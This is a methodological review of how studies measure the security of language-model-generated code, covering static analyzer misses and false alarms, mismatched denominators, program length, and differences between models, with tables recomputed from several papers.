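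*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) measured functionality and security on the same tasks for three methods of getting models to write secure code. SafeCoder trains a model further on examples of secure and insecure code. SVEN adds learned numerical inputs before the prompt to steer the model toward secure code. PromSec repeatedly scans the code, repairs it and rewrites the prompt. The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose tests cover functionality and security. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), its developers paired each task with a secure and an insecure solution and checked that the secure one passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test.

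Each percentage in the first four columns below is a share of all the outputs Tessa and colleagues requested, including those the model did not produce.

| Method | No output | Not flagged by CodeQL | Non-functional | Functional and secure | Non-functional share of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 20.6% | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 50–69% |
| SafeCoder | 26.6% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% | 44–57% |
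| PromSec | 0% | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 59–61% |

CodeQL flagged nothing in 64.8% of SafeCoder's outputs, but only 3.0% both worked and passed the security tests. Tessa and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and conclude that CodeQL overestimates security by a factor of 21.6. However, a harmless program that gives the wrong answer counts toward the first figure but not the second, even though CodeQL was right not to flag it. The factor of 21.6 therefore combines weaknesses that CodeQL missed with programs that don't work. To measure CodeQL's error alone, we would need to know how many working programs it left unflagged and how many of those were insecure.

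The paper's abstract also says that 37 to 60% of "secure" outputs were non-functional. In the results, however, 37% and 60% are shares of all requested outputs, as the table shows. The paper doesn't report how many non-functional outputs CodeQL left unflagged, but its other figures give a range. For SafeCoder, 37% of requested outputs were non-functional and CodeQL flagged 8.7%. If all the flagged outputs were non-functional, the other 28.3% were non-functional but unflagged, which is 44% of the unflagged outputs. If none of the flagged outputs were non-functional, the share is 57%. The abstract's 37% is therefore too low as a share of the SafeCoder outputs that CodeQL passed. The table's last column gives the range for all three methods.

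The exact rates are uncertain because two of the paper's figures for SafeCoder conflict. The paper reports that 3.0% of outputs pass the tests, but its second analysis reports that 10.2% pass the tests as well as CodeQL, Bandit and a GPT-4o judge. Outputs cannot pass all four checks more often than they pass the tests alone, so at least one figure must be wrong or use a different definition. With either figure, far fewer outputs would be both functional and secure than would be free of flags.

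*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025; later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*) examined what the broken code contained. The study tested the same three methods and a fourth, CodeGuard+, which changes how the model selects each next piece of text. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a function that passed all its tests but let outside input determine where it created a directory. With CodeGuard+, the model produced only the import statements and the function's opening line. This output counted as secure because it contained nothing for the static analyzers to flag.

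Dai and colleagues counted the cases where DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but was insecure, and the new one was broken but not flagged as insecure. They found 183 on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks.

- In 60% to 92% of the cases, depending on the method, the model had removed the code related to the weakness without replacing it. PromSec had the highest share.
- Some outputs from SVEN and CodeGuard+ were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.
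- CodeGuard+ and PromSec sometimes led the model to write code that had nothing to do with the task.
- A few programs still contained a weakness that the analyzers had missed.

General damage to the model's programming ability must explain part of the security gain, along with the deletion of risky operations, because the methods also broke programs that had no flagged weakness to remove. Among DeepSeek-Coder's programs that originally worked and had no flags, between 28% and 70% stopped working but remained unflagged.

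The effect also appears in a stronger model. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, the share of programs that Bearer, another static analyzer, did not flag rose from 64% to 69%, which would look like an improvement on its own. However, the share that passed all functional tests fell from 60% to 46%, and the share that passed them with no flag from any of three analyzers fell from 38% to 36%.

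### Different denominators in the same table

Even a study that tests both functionality and security can compute the two rates over different sets of outputs. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents plan, write and review code, and evaluates it on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks with tests for functionality and security. The paper computes its functional rate and its joint rate (the share of programs that both work and are secure) over all outputs, but its security rate over only those that compile.

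Yu and colleagues state this rule and report how many programs failed to compile, so we can recalculate the rates. The table shows four of the models they tested with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Did not compile | Secure, of compiled | Secure, of all | Functional and secure, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54 of 119 | 50.8% | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 18 of 119 | 44.6% | 37.8% | 34.5% |
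| GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 119 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 119 | 53.9% | 52.1% | 50.4% |

Among compiled programs, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 appears more secure than the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and about level with GPT-4o-mini. Over all outputs, it comes last by a wide margin because almost half of its programs do not compile. The security rate, which covers only compiled programs, better reflects how secure that code is, while the joint rate, which covers all outputs, better reflects how often a user gets a secure program. A reader who compares the two rates without noticing their different denominators could easily misjudge how much of the difference comes from broken code.

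Leaving out programs that do not compile can also make a harmful method look helpful. Yu and colleagues compared their system with SecGuide, which finds relevant security guidelines and adds them to the prompt. With the DeepSeek model, SecGuide raised the security rate among programs that compiled from 44.6% (45 of 101) to 54.5% (24 of 44). But the number of programs that did not compile rose from 18 to 75, and the number that were both functional and secure fell from 41 to 15.

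This problem does not undermine the paper's main claims for its own system, because they rest on the joint rate, which has the same denominator throughout. Broken outputs also cannot be responsible for the difference between two models in its BaxBench results. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 produced working applications for almost the same share of the 392 tasks, 45.7% and 45.2%. GPT-4o produced applications that both worked and withstood the exploits for 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so for 35.7%. Exploits therefore succeeded on about 54% of GPT-4o's working applications and 21% of GPT-5.1's, although the two models' working applications may not have been for the same tasks.

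## What analyzers miss and misflag, and whether it depends on the model

If a study counts only working programs, its reported insecure-code rate depends on the true share of insecure programs v, the analyzer's recall r and its false-positive rate e. Researchers have measured r and e by comparing analyzer results with human review, security tests and exploits. Their estimates vary greatly between test sets. Variation between models matters more for a trend across model sizes, and the much smaller body of evidence on it gives some cause for concern.

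### Why analyzers miss weaknesses

An analyzer finds only what its rules describe, and many types of weakness have no rule. *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) presents 130 Python prompts that cover 75 CWEs. *DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024) reports that CodeQL's Python queries cover 44 CWEs, so at least 31 of the 75 would have no query of their own. Some of these gaps are hard to close. For example, it is hard to write a rule that detects a missing permission check on a page for deleting accounts, because often nothing in the code indicates that the page should have one.

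Other rules cover only some of the ways to make a mistake. One CodeQL rule for Python looks for programs that test whether a web address is safe by searching it for a trusted name:

```
if "example.com" in url:
    return redirect(url)
```

An attacker can get past this test with an address on another site that contains the text `example.com`. The rule matches tests that use `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`, so it misses a program that makes the same mistake with Python's `find` method.

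*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) gives a subtler example of this weakness. GPT-4o often proposed code that used a regular expression, a kind of text pattern, to restrict redirects to `example.com`. An address such as `example.com@attacker.org` may still pass this check, and the browser then connects to `attacker.org` because it treats everything before the @ as a user name. The static analyzers in the study did not flag this code.

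Generated snippets pose a further problem for analyzers that trace data. Many test prompts ask for a single function, which often lacks the untrusted source that CodeQL's query for SQL injection requires. The same problem arises with some memory errors in C. The following line reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the computer keeps only 32 bits of the product, an `n` of 2^30 + 1 gives 4 instead of roughly 4 billion. The program then reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers and writes past the end. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) searched for such faults with Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. Z3 found values that trigger a fault in 90 of 250 generated programs, 68 of them in C. CodeQL flagged none of the 90. They explain that CodeQL's overflow queries flag code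 only when they find a path from an untrusted source or a known unsafe pattern.

The zero shows fairly clearly what CodeQL doesn't look for, but it is a poor estimate of CodeQL's recall. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool supplied the reference verdicts. Finding a value that causes an overflow does not prove that an attacker can supply it. Their overflow formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, whereas most current computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the `n` above causes no overflow.

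Analyzers also need descriptions of the libraries that a program calls. Without a library's description, CodeQL cannot detect that one of its functions returns untrusted data or runs a database command, as in the Pandas case described earlier. GitHub's *How AI enhances static application security testing (SAST)* (2024) says that describing popular libraries is hard work because they change often. A model that uses new or obscure libraries more often could therefore get fewer flags for the same mistakes.

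Analyzers can miss an unsafe call to even a familiar library if the snippet is incomplete. Cotroneo and colleagues asked for code that reads YAML data. A typical answer called `yaml.load`, a function that can execute commands hidden in the data, but omitted the line `import yaml`. CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, PyT, reported nothing. A likely reason is that the tools rely on the import to identify the function. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the miss to the tools' inability to build a syntax tree, but this is less likely because Python can parse a file with a missing import. The snippet would crash on its own, but if a programmer pastes it into a file that already imports the library, it will run and be vulnerable.

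Finally, some flaws appear only when a program runs. A payment program that checks the balance and then subtracts the amount may handle single requests safely but pay out twice when two arrive together. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* lists run-time behavior among the main things static analyzers miss, along with errors in logic, authentication and configuration.

### Why analyzers flag safe code

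The best evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary human-written software. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities. They took 50 false alarms from each of the ten queries that produced the most, and worked out by hand why each of the 500 was false.

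| Why the flagged code was safe | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A check or other constraint prevents the attack | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a folder named in a web request, but only if the name belongs to a registered dataset |
| Attackers cannot reach the code | 29.4% | Apache Tika builds an SQL command from pieces of text in an offline evaluation tool |
| Only trusted people control the data or see the output | 27.6% | Apache Kylin puts text from a request into a file name, but only administrators can make the request |
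| The program does release a lock that seemed to stay closed | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a cleanup block that always runs |
| The final operation is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes data to an internal stream, and CodeQL treats this as writing to a web page |

In most of these cases, CodeQL had correctly found its target pattern. In the Jena example, text from the request does reach the command that deletes the folder, but CodeQL did not recognize that the checks along the way were sufficient. Misses and false alarms can thus both result from a missing description of a library function. CodeQL misses an attack if the function runs commands and raises a false alarm if it makes data safe.

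The percentages come from a sample with equal numbers from each query, so they are not shares of all CodeQL false alarms. One query, which looks for user input in log files, produced 11,613 of the 19,456 false alarms. The causes also varied by query. For SQL injection, half of the false alarms were in code such as tests and examples, while for path traversal about half were due to explicit checks.

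Some of these causes matter less for generated snippets, which seldom come with test folders or administrator accounts. But a lone function doesn't show who will call it, so whoever labels it has to make assumptions about its context. A flag on a file-handling function is correct if strangers can call it and false if only administrators can. Two studies that assume different callers can therefore report different false-positive rates for the same analyzer on the same code.

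The most common cause of false alarms, a check that the analyzer doesn't recognize, can easily occur within a single function, and how often it occurs might depend on the model's ability. Suppose a weak model passes a visitor's text straight to a file operation, while a strong model writes its own adequate check and runs it on the text first. If the analyzer doesn't recognize the check, it flags both programs. The flag rate stays the same while security improves, because correct flags become false alarms. In the formula, v falls and e rises. Sajadi and colleagues did not study code from language models, so their results show only that the cause is common.

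They also rewrote CodeQL queries to recognize the patterns they had found. The rewritten queries removed 409 of the 500 false alarms, but only 15.8% of the roughly 20,000 false reports from the same ten queries, because many of the patterns relied on details of particular projects. The rewritten queries also dropped 7 of the 56 reports that pointed to known vulnerabilities. Rules adjusted to one body of code can evidently work much less well on another, and the same may be true of rules adjusted to one model's code and applied to another's.

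CodeQL also missed most of the known vulnerabilities in these projects, detecting 7 of the 81 that the ten queries should have covered. These flaws had survived in published software, so they were probably harder to find than the average flaw in a generated snippet.

### Checking the verdicts by hand

Firouzi and Ghafari provide the largest of these comparisons on generated code. They used 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targeted one of MITRE's Top 25 weaknesses, and GPT-4o critiqued and revised its code before giving a final version. One reviewer labeled every program for whether it contained the targeted weakness. A second labeled one program per task, and the two agreed very closely. By these labels, 39% of the programs were insecure.

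CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, while Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52. The table converts these figures into approximate numbers of programs.

| Analyzer | Insecure, flagged | Insecure, missed | Secure, flagged | Secure, not flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 140 | 280 | 70 | 590 | 68% |
| Semgrep | 230 | 190 | 210 | 450 | 63% |

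Semgrep flagged about 40% of the programs, almost exactly the share that the reviewers found insecure. It missed about 190 insecure programs and flagged about 210 secure ones, so its errors nearly canceled. CodeQL flagged only 20%, about half the share that the reviewers found insecure, but it classified more programs correctly than Semgrep did. An accurate total is no evidence that an analyzer is accurate on single programs, or that its total would stay accurate for another model.

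The paper's text says that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's are correct. However, its recall and precision figures imply the 68% and 63% shown here, which put CodeQL ahead. The analyzers do poorly on either set of figures, since calling every program secure would be right 61% of the time.

The same counts give a false-positive rate of about 11% for CodeQL and about 32% for Semgrep. When an analyzer's error rates are the same for both models, the difference it measures between them is the true difference multiplied by r − e, which is only 0.23 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Semgrep. If these error rates applied to two models whose true insecure shares differed by 20 percentage points, either analyzer would show a difference of less than 5 points.

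Combining the tools would help little, because Semgrep found most of what CodeQL found. Both tools flagged 30% of the insecure programs, and at least one flagged about 58%, only slightly more than Semgrep alone. The false-positive rates are less certain than the recall, because the reviewers looked only for the targeted weakness. The analyzers often reported other types of weakness, and the published precision may count some correct reports as errors.

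SecurityEval shows an even larger gap. Siddiq and Santos gave its 130 prompts to GitHub Copilot and to InCoder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and checked the generated code by hand and with CodeQL and Bandit.

| Method of checking | InCoder programs found vulnerable | Copilot programs found vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20 of 130 (15.4%) | 24 of 130 (18.5%) |
| Bandit | 12 of 130 (9.2%) | 14 of 130 (10.8%) |
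| By hand | 88 of 130 (67.7%) | 96 of 130 (73.8%) |

For Copilot, the insecure-code rate from manual review is four times the CodeQL rate and almost seven times the Bandit rate. Part of the gap exists because the tools did not cover many of the 75 weakness types. A flag also counted only if its CWE number matched the one assigned to the prompt. Several CWEs can describe the same mistake, so an analyzer could find the right flaw but report it under a different number, and the flag would not count.

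Analyzers can be much more accurate on tasks that suit them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, checked 40 generated programs by hand and found that CodeQL was right about 37 of them (95.0% precision, 90.5% recall). Their prompts came from earlier benchmarks with 41 matching CodeQL queries, 12 of them written for specific scenarios. The benchmark's developers had inspected these queries by hand and reported one false alarm and one miss, which the CodeQL team corrected.

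In one of the three errors, CodeQL warned that a number might overflow its text buffer, but the number was between 0 and 1 and the buffer held 100 characters. In another, a C program allocated memory and used it without checking that the allocation had succeeded, and the applied query missed this.

The recall of 90.5% is probably too high for the study as a whole, because Sun and colleagues sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, while CodeQL flagged only roughly 30% of programs across the study's unmodified models. CodeQL missed a weakness in 2 of the 20 unflagged programs in the sample. If the sample's error rates hold for all the programs from those models, CodeQL correctly flagged about 28% of them and missed a weakness in about 7%, for a recall of about 80%. Because the sample included only 20 unflagged programs, the true recall could easily be below 60%. Even so, CodeQL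 seems to have worked far better here than in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, although both used generated code. Published recall figures for CodeQL are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and queries used.

### Do the errors differ between models?

Firouzi and Ghafari examined only one model, so their results cannot show whether an analyzer errs more on one model's code than on another's. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* has the most useful data on this question. It compares Semgrep and Bandit flags with an independent security verdict for the working programs of the three models introduced earlier. That verdict comes from exploits on BaxBench, security tests on SecEvalPlus (140 tasks from CodeSecEval) and GPT-5.1 on RiskyPy. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the other published figures.

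| Test set | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 70% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 71% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 86% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 8% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 6% |
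| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 31% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 36% |

On RiskyPy, the analyzers rank the models in reverse order. DeepSeek's working programs are insecure least often according to the judge, but the analyzers flag them most often. From Qwen2.5-72B to DeepSeek, the insecure share falls by 12.5 percentage points and the flag rate rises by 12.8. Under the formula for differential error from section 2, the real improvement in security contributes −1.2 points to this rise, and the change in the analyzers' errors contributes +14.0. Of those 14 points, about 6 come from higher recall on DeepSeek's code and 8 from more false alarms.

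The high recall on RiskyPy is misleading. The analyzers flag most working programs whether or not they are secure, as expected for tasks selected partly because an analyzer had flagged a solution. A tool that flagged 90% of programs at random would also have a recall of about 90%. Here r − e is only about 0.1 for each model, so the flag rate would barely fall if the code became more secure, even if the analyzers' errors stayed constant. A fairly small change in those errors was therefore enough to reverse the trend.

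One Semgrep rule shows how such a change can arise. It flags Python programs that use the `urllib` library to request a web address computed while the program runs. Many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests, which are dangerous if an attacker can choose the address. When Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep during generation for their Steering method, this rule interrupted 73 DeepSeek programs and none from either Qwen model. The Qwen models may have made similar requests through a different library, which would avoid the rule without making the programs any safer. The paper doesn't report how much of the difference in flag rates is due to this rule.

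Another explanation is that the judge, not the analyzers, is inconsistent across models. GPT-5.1 might grade DeepSeek's code too leniently, as the judges in Li's study did with more capable agents. That could exaggerate DeepSeek's advantage on RiskyPy, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The security tests on SecEvalPlus and the exploits on BaxBench don't rely on a judge, and they also find DeepSeek's working programs insecure least often.

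Chance is harder to rule out because, as on BaxBench, the working programs of DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B come from three runs of the same tasks. If three attempts at a task give little more information than one, the differences in recall and in the false-positive rate could be due to chance.

SecEvalPlus has the opposite problem to RiskyPy. The analyzers flag only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs, because many of the targeted weaknesses have no code pattern that a rule could match. The insecure share falls from 87.3% for the smallest model to 62.0% for DeepSeek, while the flag rate only drops from 5.9% to 3.5%. The flag rates are based on 6, 15 and 12 flagged programs, so even the direction of this drop could be due to chance. Judged by flags alone, all three models would appear to write secure code at least 94% of the time.

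Analyzer recall is around 5% on SecEvalPlus and at least 80% on RiskyPy, so the kind of weakness affects recall far more than the choice of model does on either set. The changing mix of weaknesses described in section 2 could therefore have a large effect when two models produce different kinds of weaknesses.

On BaxBench, the analyzers have a lower recall and a higher false-positive rate on DeepSeek's code than on Qwen2.5-72B's, but both differences are small for this number of programs. The smallest model again has too few working programs to compare.

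The two Qwen models are the closest thing to a test of size, since they belong to one family and the larger has about five times as many parameters. On RiskyPy, the analyzers' recall and false-positive rates each differ by about one percentage point between the two models. On SecEvalPlus, recall is 5.6% and 5.3%. The analyzers' error rates thus look roughly constant between these two sizes and differ clearly only for DeepSeek. Because the three models also differ in the other ways noted in section 3, DeepSeek's different error rates cannot be attributed to size, and even the Qwen pair is not a clean test. Lunghi and colleagues also tested only Python and did not use CodeQL, whose data-flow analysis might give different results.

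Two other studies allow rough comparisons between models, and their results differ. In SecurityEval, CodeQL's count of insecure programs is 23% of the manual count for InCoder and 25% for Copilot, and Bandit's is 14% and 15%. Each tool understates both models' rates by a similar factor and ranks the models in the same order as the manual check. Siddiq and Santos suggest from this that automated checks could help to compare two techniques quickly. Constant error across models would produce such similar ratios, but this is a weak test because the models differ by only eight programs in the manual count and four in CodeQL's. The ratios are also not recall, because some flags may have been wrong.

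In *DeVAIC*, by contrast, Semgrep's recall appears to range from 0.51 to 0.69 across code from four AI generators. If 40% of each generator's programs were insecure and Semgrep raised no false alarms, the insecure-code rates it reported would still range from about 20% to 28%. The generators are competing products, not different sizes of one model, so this range is not direct evidence about any trend with model size.

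No published study seems to report an analyzer's recall and false-positive rate on code from several sizes of the same model. The existing evidence makes it likely that these errors depend somewhat on the model, but does not show whether they grow or shrink with its size.

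## Longer programs, added features and conventional style

An analyzer's error rates may differ between models partly because models write different kinds of programs. A more capable model might write longer programs, add features that the task didn't require, or use well-known libraries in familiar ways. All of these can change an insecure-code rate, partly through measurement error and partly through a real change in risk.

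### How length affects the rate

Suppose each line of a program has the same small chance q of drawing a flag, independently of the other lines. A program of L lines avoids being flagged only if every line does, so

```
P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − q)^L
```

With q = 0.005, or one flag per 200 lines on average, the analyzer flags about 10% of 20-line programs and 33% of 80-line programs. If the flags are correct, the longer programs are insecure more often. If the flags are all false alarms, the extra length has raised only the false-positive rate e, and a model that writes long, secure programs looks less secure than one that writes short, secure ones.

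Studies treat program length differently depending on what they count. The insecure-code rate counts programs with at least one flaw, so a program with ten flaws counts the same as a program with one. Vulnerability density is the number of flaws per thousand lines, which a reviewer can use to estimate how many to expect in a given amount of code. Flaws per task measures how many flaws a user takes on to get one job done, however long the code is.

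Adding harmless code can lower a program's flaw density without making the program safer. A 20-line program with one SQL injection vulnerability has 50 flaws per thousand lines. If the model adds 60 lines of harmless logging, the density falls to 12.5, but an attacker can still exploit the same vulnerability. Dividing by length is a fair correction only if the extra lines are as risky as the rest.

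### Measured lengths and flaws

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the models do identical tasks. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and scanned the results with SonarQube, a static analyzer made by their employer, Sonar. In the table, lines and vulnerabilities per task are calculated from the published totals. The pass rate covers only two of the three task sets, because the third had no tests.

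| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Vulnerabilities per 100 tasks | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model, has the fewest vulnerabilities per task. Claude Sonnet 4 has the most per task but the fewest per thousand lines. It had about twice as many vulnerabilities as OpenCoder-8B (141 against 67) in about three times as much code. The additional code may have been written more carefully, or it may have consisted largely of lines where little can go wrong, and the rate per thousand lines can't distinguish these explanations.

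Sabra and colleagues also report 2.11 issues of all kinds per passing task for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B. These figures match the total number of issues in all programs, working or not, divided by the estimated number of passing tasks, so they are not the average number of issues in a working program.

A much larger study, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), found almost no relation between a model's average program length and its share of vulnerable programs. It used 331,000 C programs that compiled, written by nine models that are now long out of date. The researchers checked each program for up to 500 seconds with ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program violate a safety property, for example by writing past the end of a buffer. Removing near-duplicates left 310,531 programs, averaging 85.77 lines, and ESBMC found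 violations in 62.07% of them.

| Model | Average lines | Vulnerable | No violation | Undecided | Violations per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 103.6 | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 16.5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 98.9 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.8 | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 29.5 |
| Code Llama 13B | 83.4 | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 26.0 |
| Falcon2-11B | 77.8 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | not given |
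| Llama 2 13B | 75.5 | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.1 | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 25.4 |
| Falcon-180B | 71.9 | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 67.3 | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 43.7 |

Across the nine models, the correlation between average program length and the share of vulnerable programs is about −0.06. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because the prompt asked every model for at least 50 lines, which narrowed the differences in length, and because the models also differ in many other ways.

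Tihanyi and colleagues suggest that violations per line might be the fairest measure, and GPT-4o-mini does best on it. But GPT-4o-mini also has the smallest share of programs that ESBMC cleared and the largest share that it could not decide in time. An undecided program apparently adds lines without adding violations, so long or complex code can look safer because ESBMC doesn't finish checking it. Among the programs that ESBMC did decide, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's were vulnerable, compared with 85% of Gemma-7B's, although Gemma-7B has by far the most violations per line.

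The study's totals also allow a rough test of the length formula. ESBMC found 765,366 violations, or about 0.029 per line and 2.5 per file. (The paper's reported average of 3.97 vulnerabilities per file covers only vulnerable files.) At that rate, the formula predicts at least one violation in 92% of programs of average length, well above the 62% found. Undecided programs explain some of the gap, but if we exclude them and assume the rest have average length, the prediction is 97% and the actual figure is 88%. The remaining gap suggests that violations cluster, as they would if a program that reads one input unsafely tends to read the others the same way. Clustering means that extra length raises the insecure-code rate less than the formula predicts.

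Extra lines can also make a program safer. *Security of LLM-generated Code* describes a task in which a program takes a web address from the user and checks whether the site responds. IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines that pasted the address into a system command, so an attacker could add their own commands. Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines that checked the address first and ran the command more safely. When the researchers asked watsonx to validate and sanitize the input, it wrote 36 lines with comparable checks.

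Over the whole study, CodeWhisperer had the fewest findings of the seven assistants (98 for 81 prompts), even though its programs were among the longest. Claude 3 also wrote long programs but had the most findings, 173. watsonx wrote the shortest programs and had the second-fewest findings, 120. Without CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), however, watsonx has the most findings (103), while CodeWhisperer still has the fewest (63).

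Most of the CWE-200 findings concerned web applications that start in debug mode, which can give an attacker a console on the server. A model can make this mistake only if it includes the line that starts the application. This may be why watsonx's short programs had so few of these findings, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Does length grow with ability?

In the Java study, the models with higher pass rates also wrote longer programs. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, found the same tendency among 73 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, and a weaker one among 29 of those models on HumanEval. By contrast, *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, reports that codebase size depended more on the model family's style than on ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote similar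 amounts of code despite a large gap in success. Researchers therefore need to measure length in each comparison rather than assume it grows with model size.

Training may also change the length of programs for reasons unrelated to security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, says that model-written code is often longer than necessary. It names training methods that favor long answers as a plausible cause, but notes that the studies behind this explanation did not examine code quality.

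Counting only working programs can make stronger models' programs longer on average, even if style stays the same, because stronger models solve more of the hard tasks, whose solutions are longer. In the data of Huang and colleagues, correct programs by Qwen3-235B averaged 11 lines on easy tasks and 41 on hard ones. Findings from Pylint, an analyzer that mostly reports style and structure problems, rose from 5.2 per program on easy tasks to 13.9 on hard ones, but fell from 45.7 to 33.8 per hundred lines.

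The tasks produced almost no security findings, so it's only a conjecture that security flags behave the same way. If they do, the stronger model's insecure-code rate would rise because its working programs include more solutions to hard tasks. Comparing models only on tasks that both solve would remove this effect.

### Features that bring real risk

A program can also become riskier without becoming longer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which follows 32 models across successive versions, gives an example from CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption. The task was to search a text for something the caller supplies. Earlier models used a plain text search, as in the first line below, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a regular expression, as in the second:

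```
found = pattern in text
found = re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The regular expression is more useful because the caller can search for any text that fits a pattern. But some patterns take extremely long to check. The pattern `(a+)+$` looks for groups of the letter a that run to the end of the text. Thirty a's followed by a b can't match, but Python tries the different ways of dividing the a's into groups before the search fails. There are more than 500 million ways to divide all thirty, and each additional a doubles the number. Since the caller supplies both the pattern and the text, an attacker can keep the server busy with one short request.

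The study tested security by running the programs on attack inputs, so the increase is not an analyzer error. It also counted only programs that passed the functional tests, so the plain search was enough to pass. The newer models added a feature the tests did not require.

Correcting for this by comparing only programs with the same features would be a mistake, because it can hide a real increase in vulnerable programs. Suppose every program with a regular expression is vulnerable and every other program is safe. If an older model uses a regular expression in 10 of 100 programs and a newer one in 60 of 100, the share of vulnerable programs rises from 10% to 60%, and users of the newer model face that increase. The adjusted comparison would show no difference between the models, because it measures only whether the newer model handles regular expressions more safely.

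### Conventional code and what an analyzer recognizes

Coding style can change how many flags an analyzer raises even when the code is equally secure. Analyzers rely on descriptions of libraries, so their recall can be higher on conventional code that uses popular libraries and lower on code that uses new ones.

Conventional code can also reduce false alarms. In one task from *Security of LLM-generated Code*, the program had to send an image to the user's browser. Gemini's code built the file path from the user's text, and CodeQL correctly flagged it because an attacker could request other files. The watsonx version called `send_from_directory`, a standard function that keeps requests inside one folder, and CodeQL did not flag it. If a larger model used such standard functions instead of its own checks, which an analyzer may not recognize, the false-positive rate on its code would fall without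 any change in security.

Other habits of experienced programmers can lower recall. They often put a repeated operation into a wrapper, a small function or macro that the rest of the program calls by a new name. A rule that looks for the original operation may miss uses of the wrapper. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports that Semgrep had a rule against the risky C function `strcpy` but did not flag a call to it inside a macro. The researchers suspect the macro caused the miss but did not confirm it.

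Tang and colleagues provide the closest test of how changes in code affect the results of an unchanged analyzer, though they used code from human projects. They collected 20,000 cases of C and C++ code from 2016 to 2025, half of them vulnerable and half containing a security fix. They compared the same projects in different years, keeping the versions of the three analyzers, CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer, the same throughout. Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

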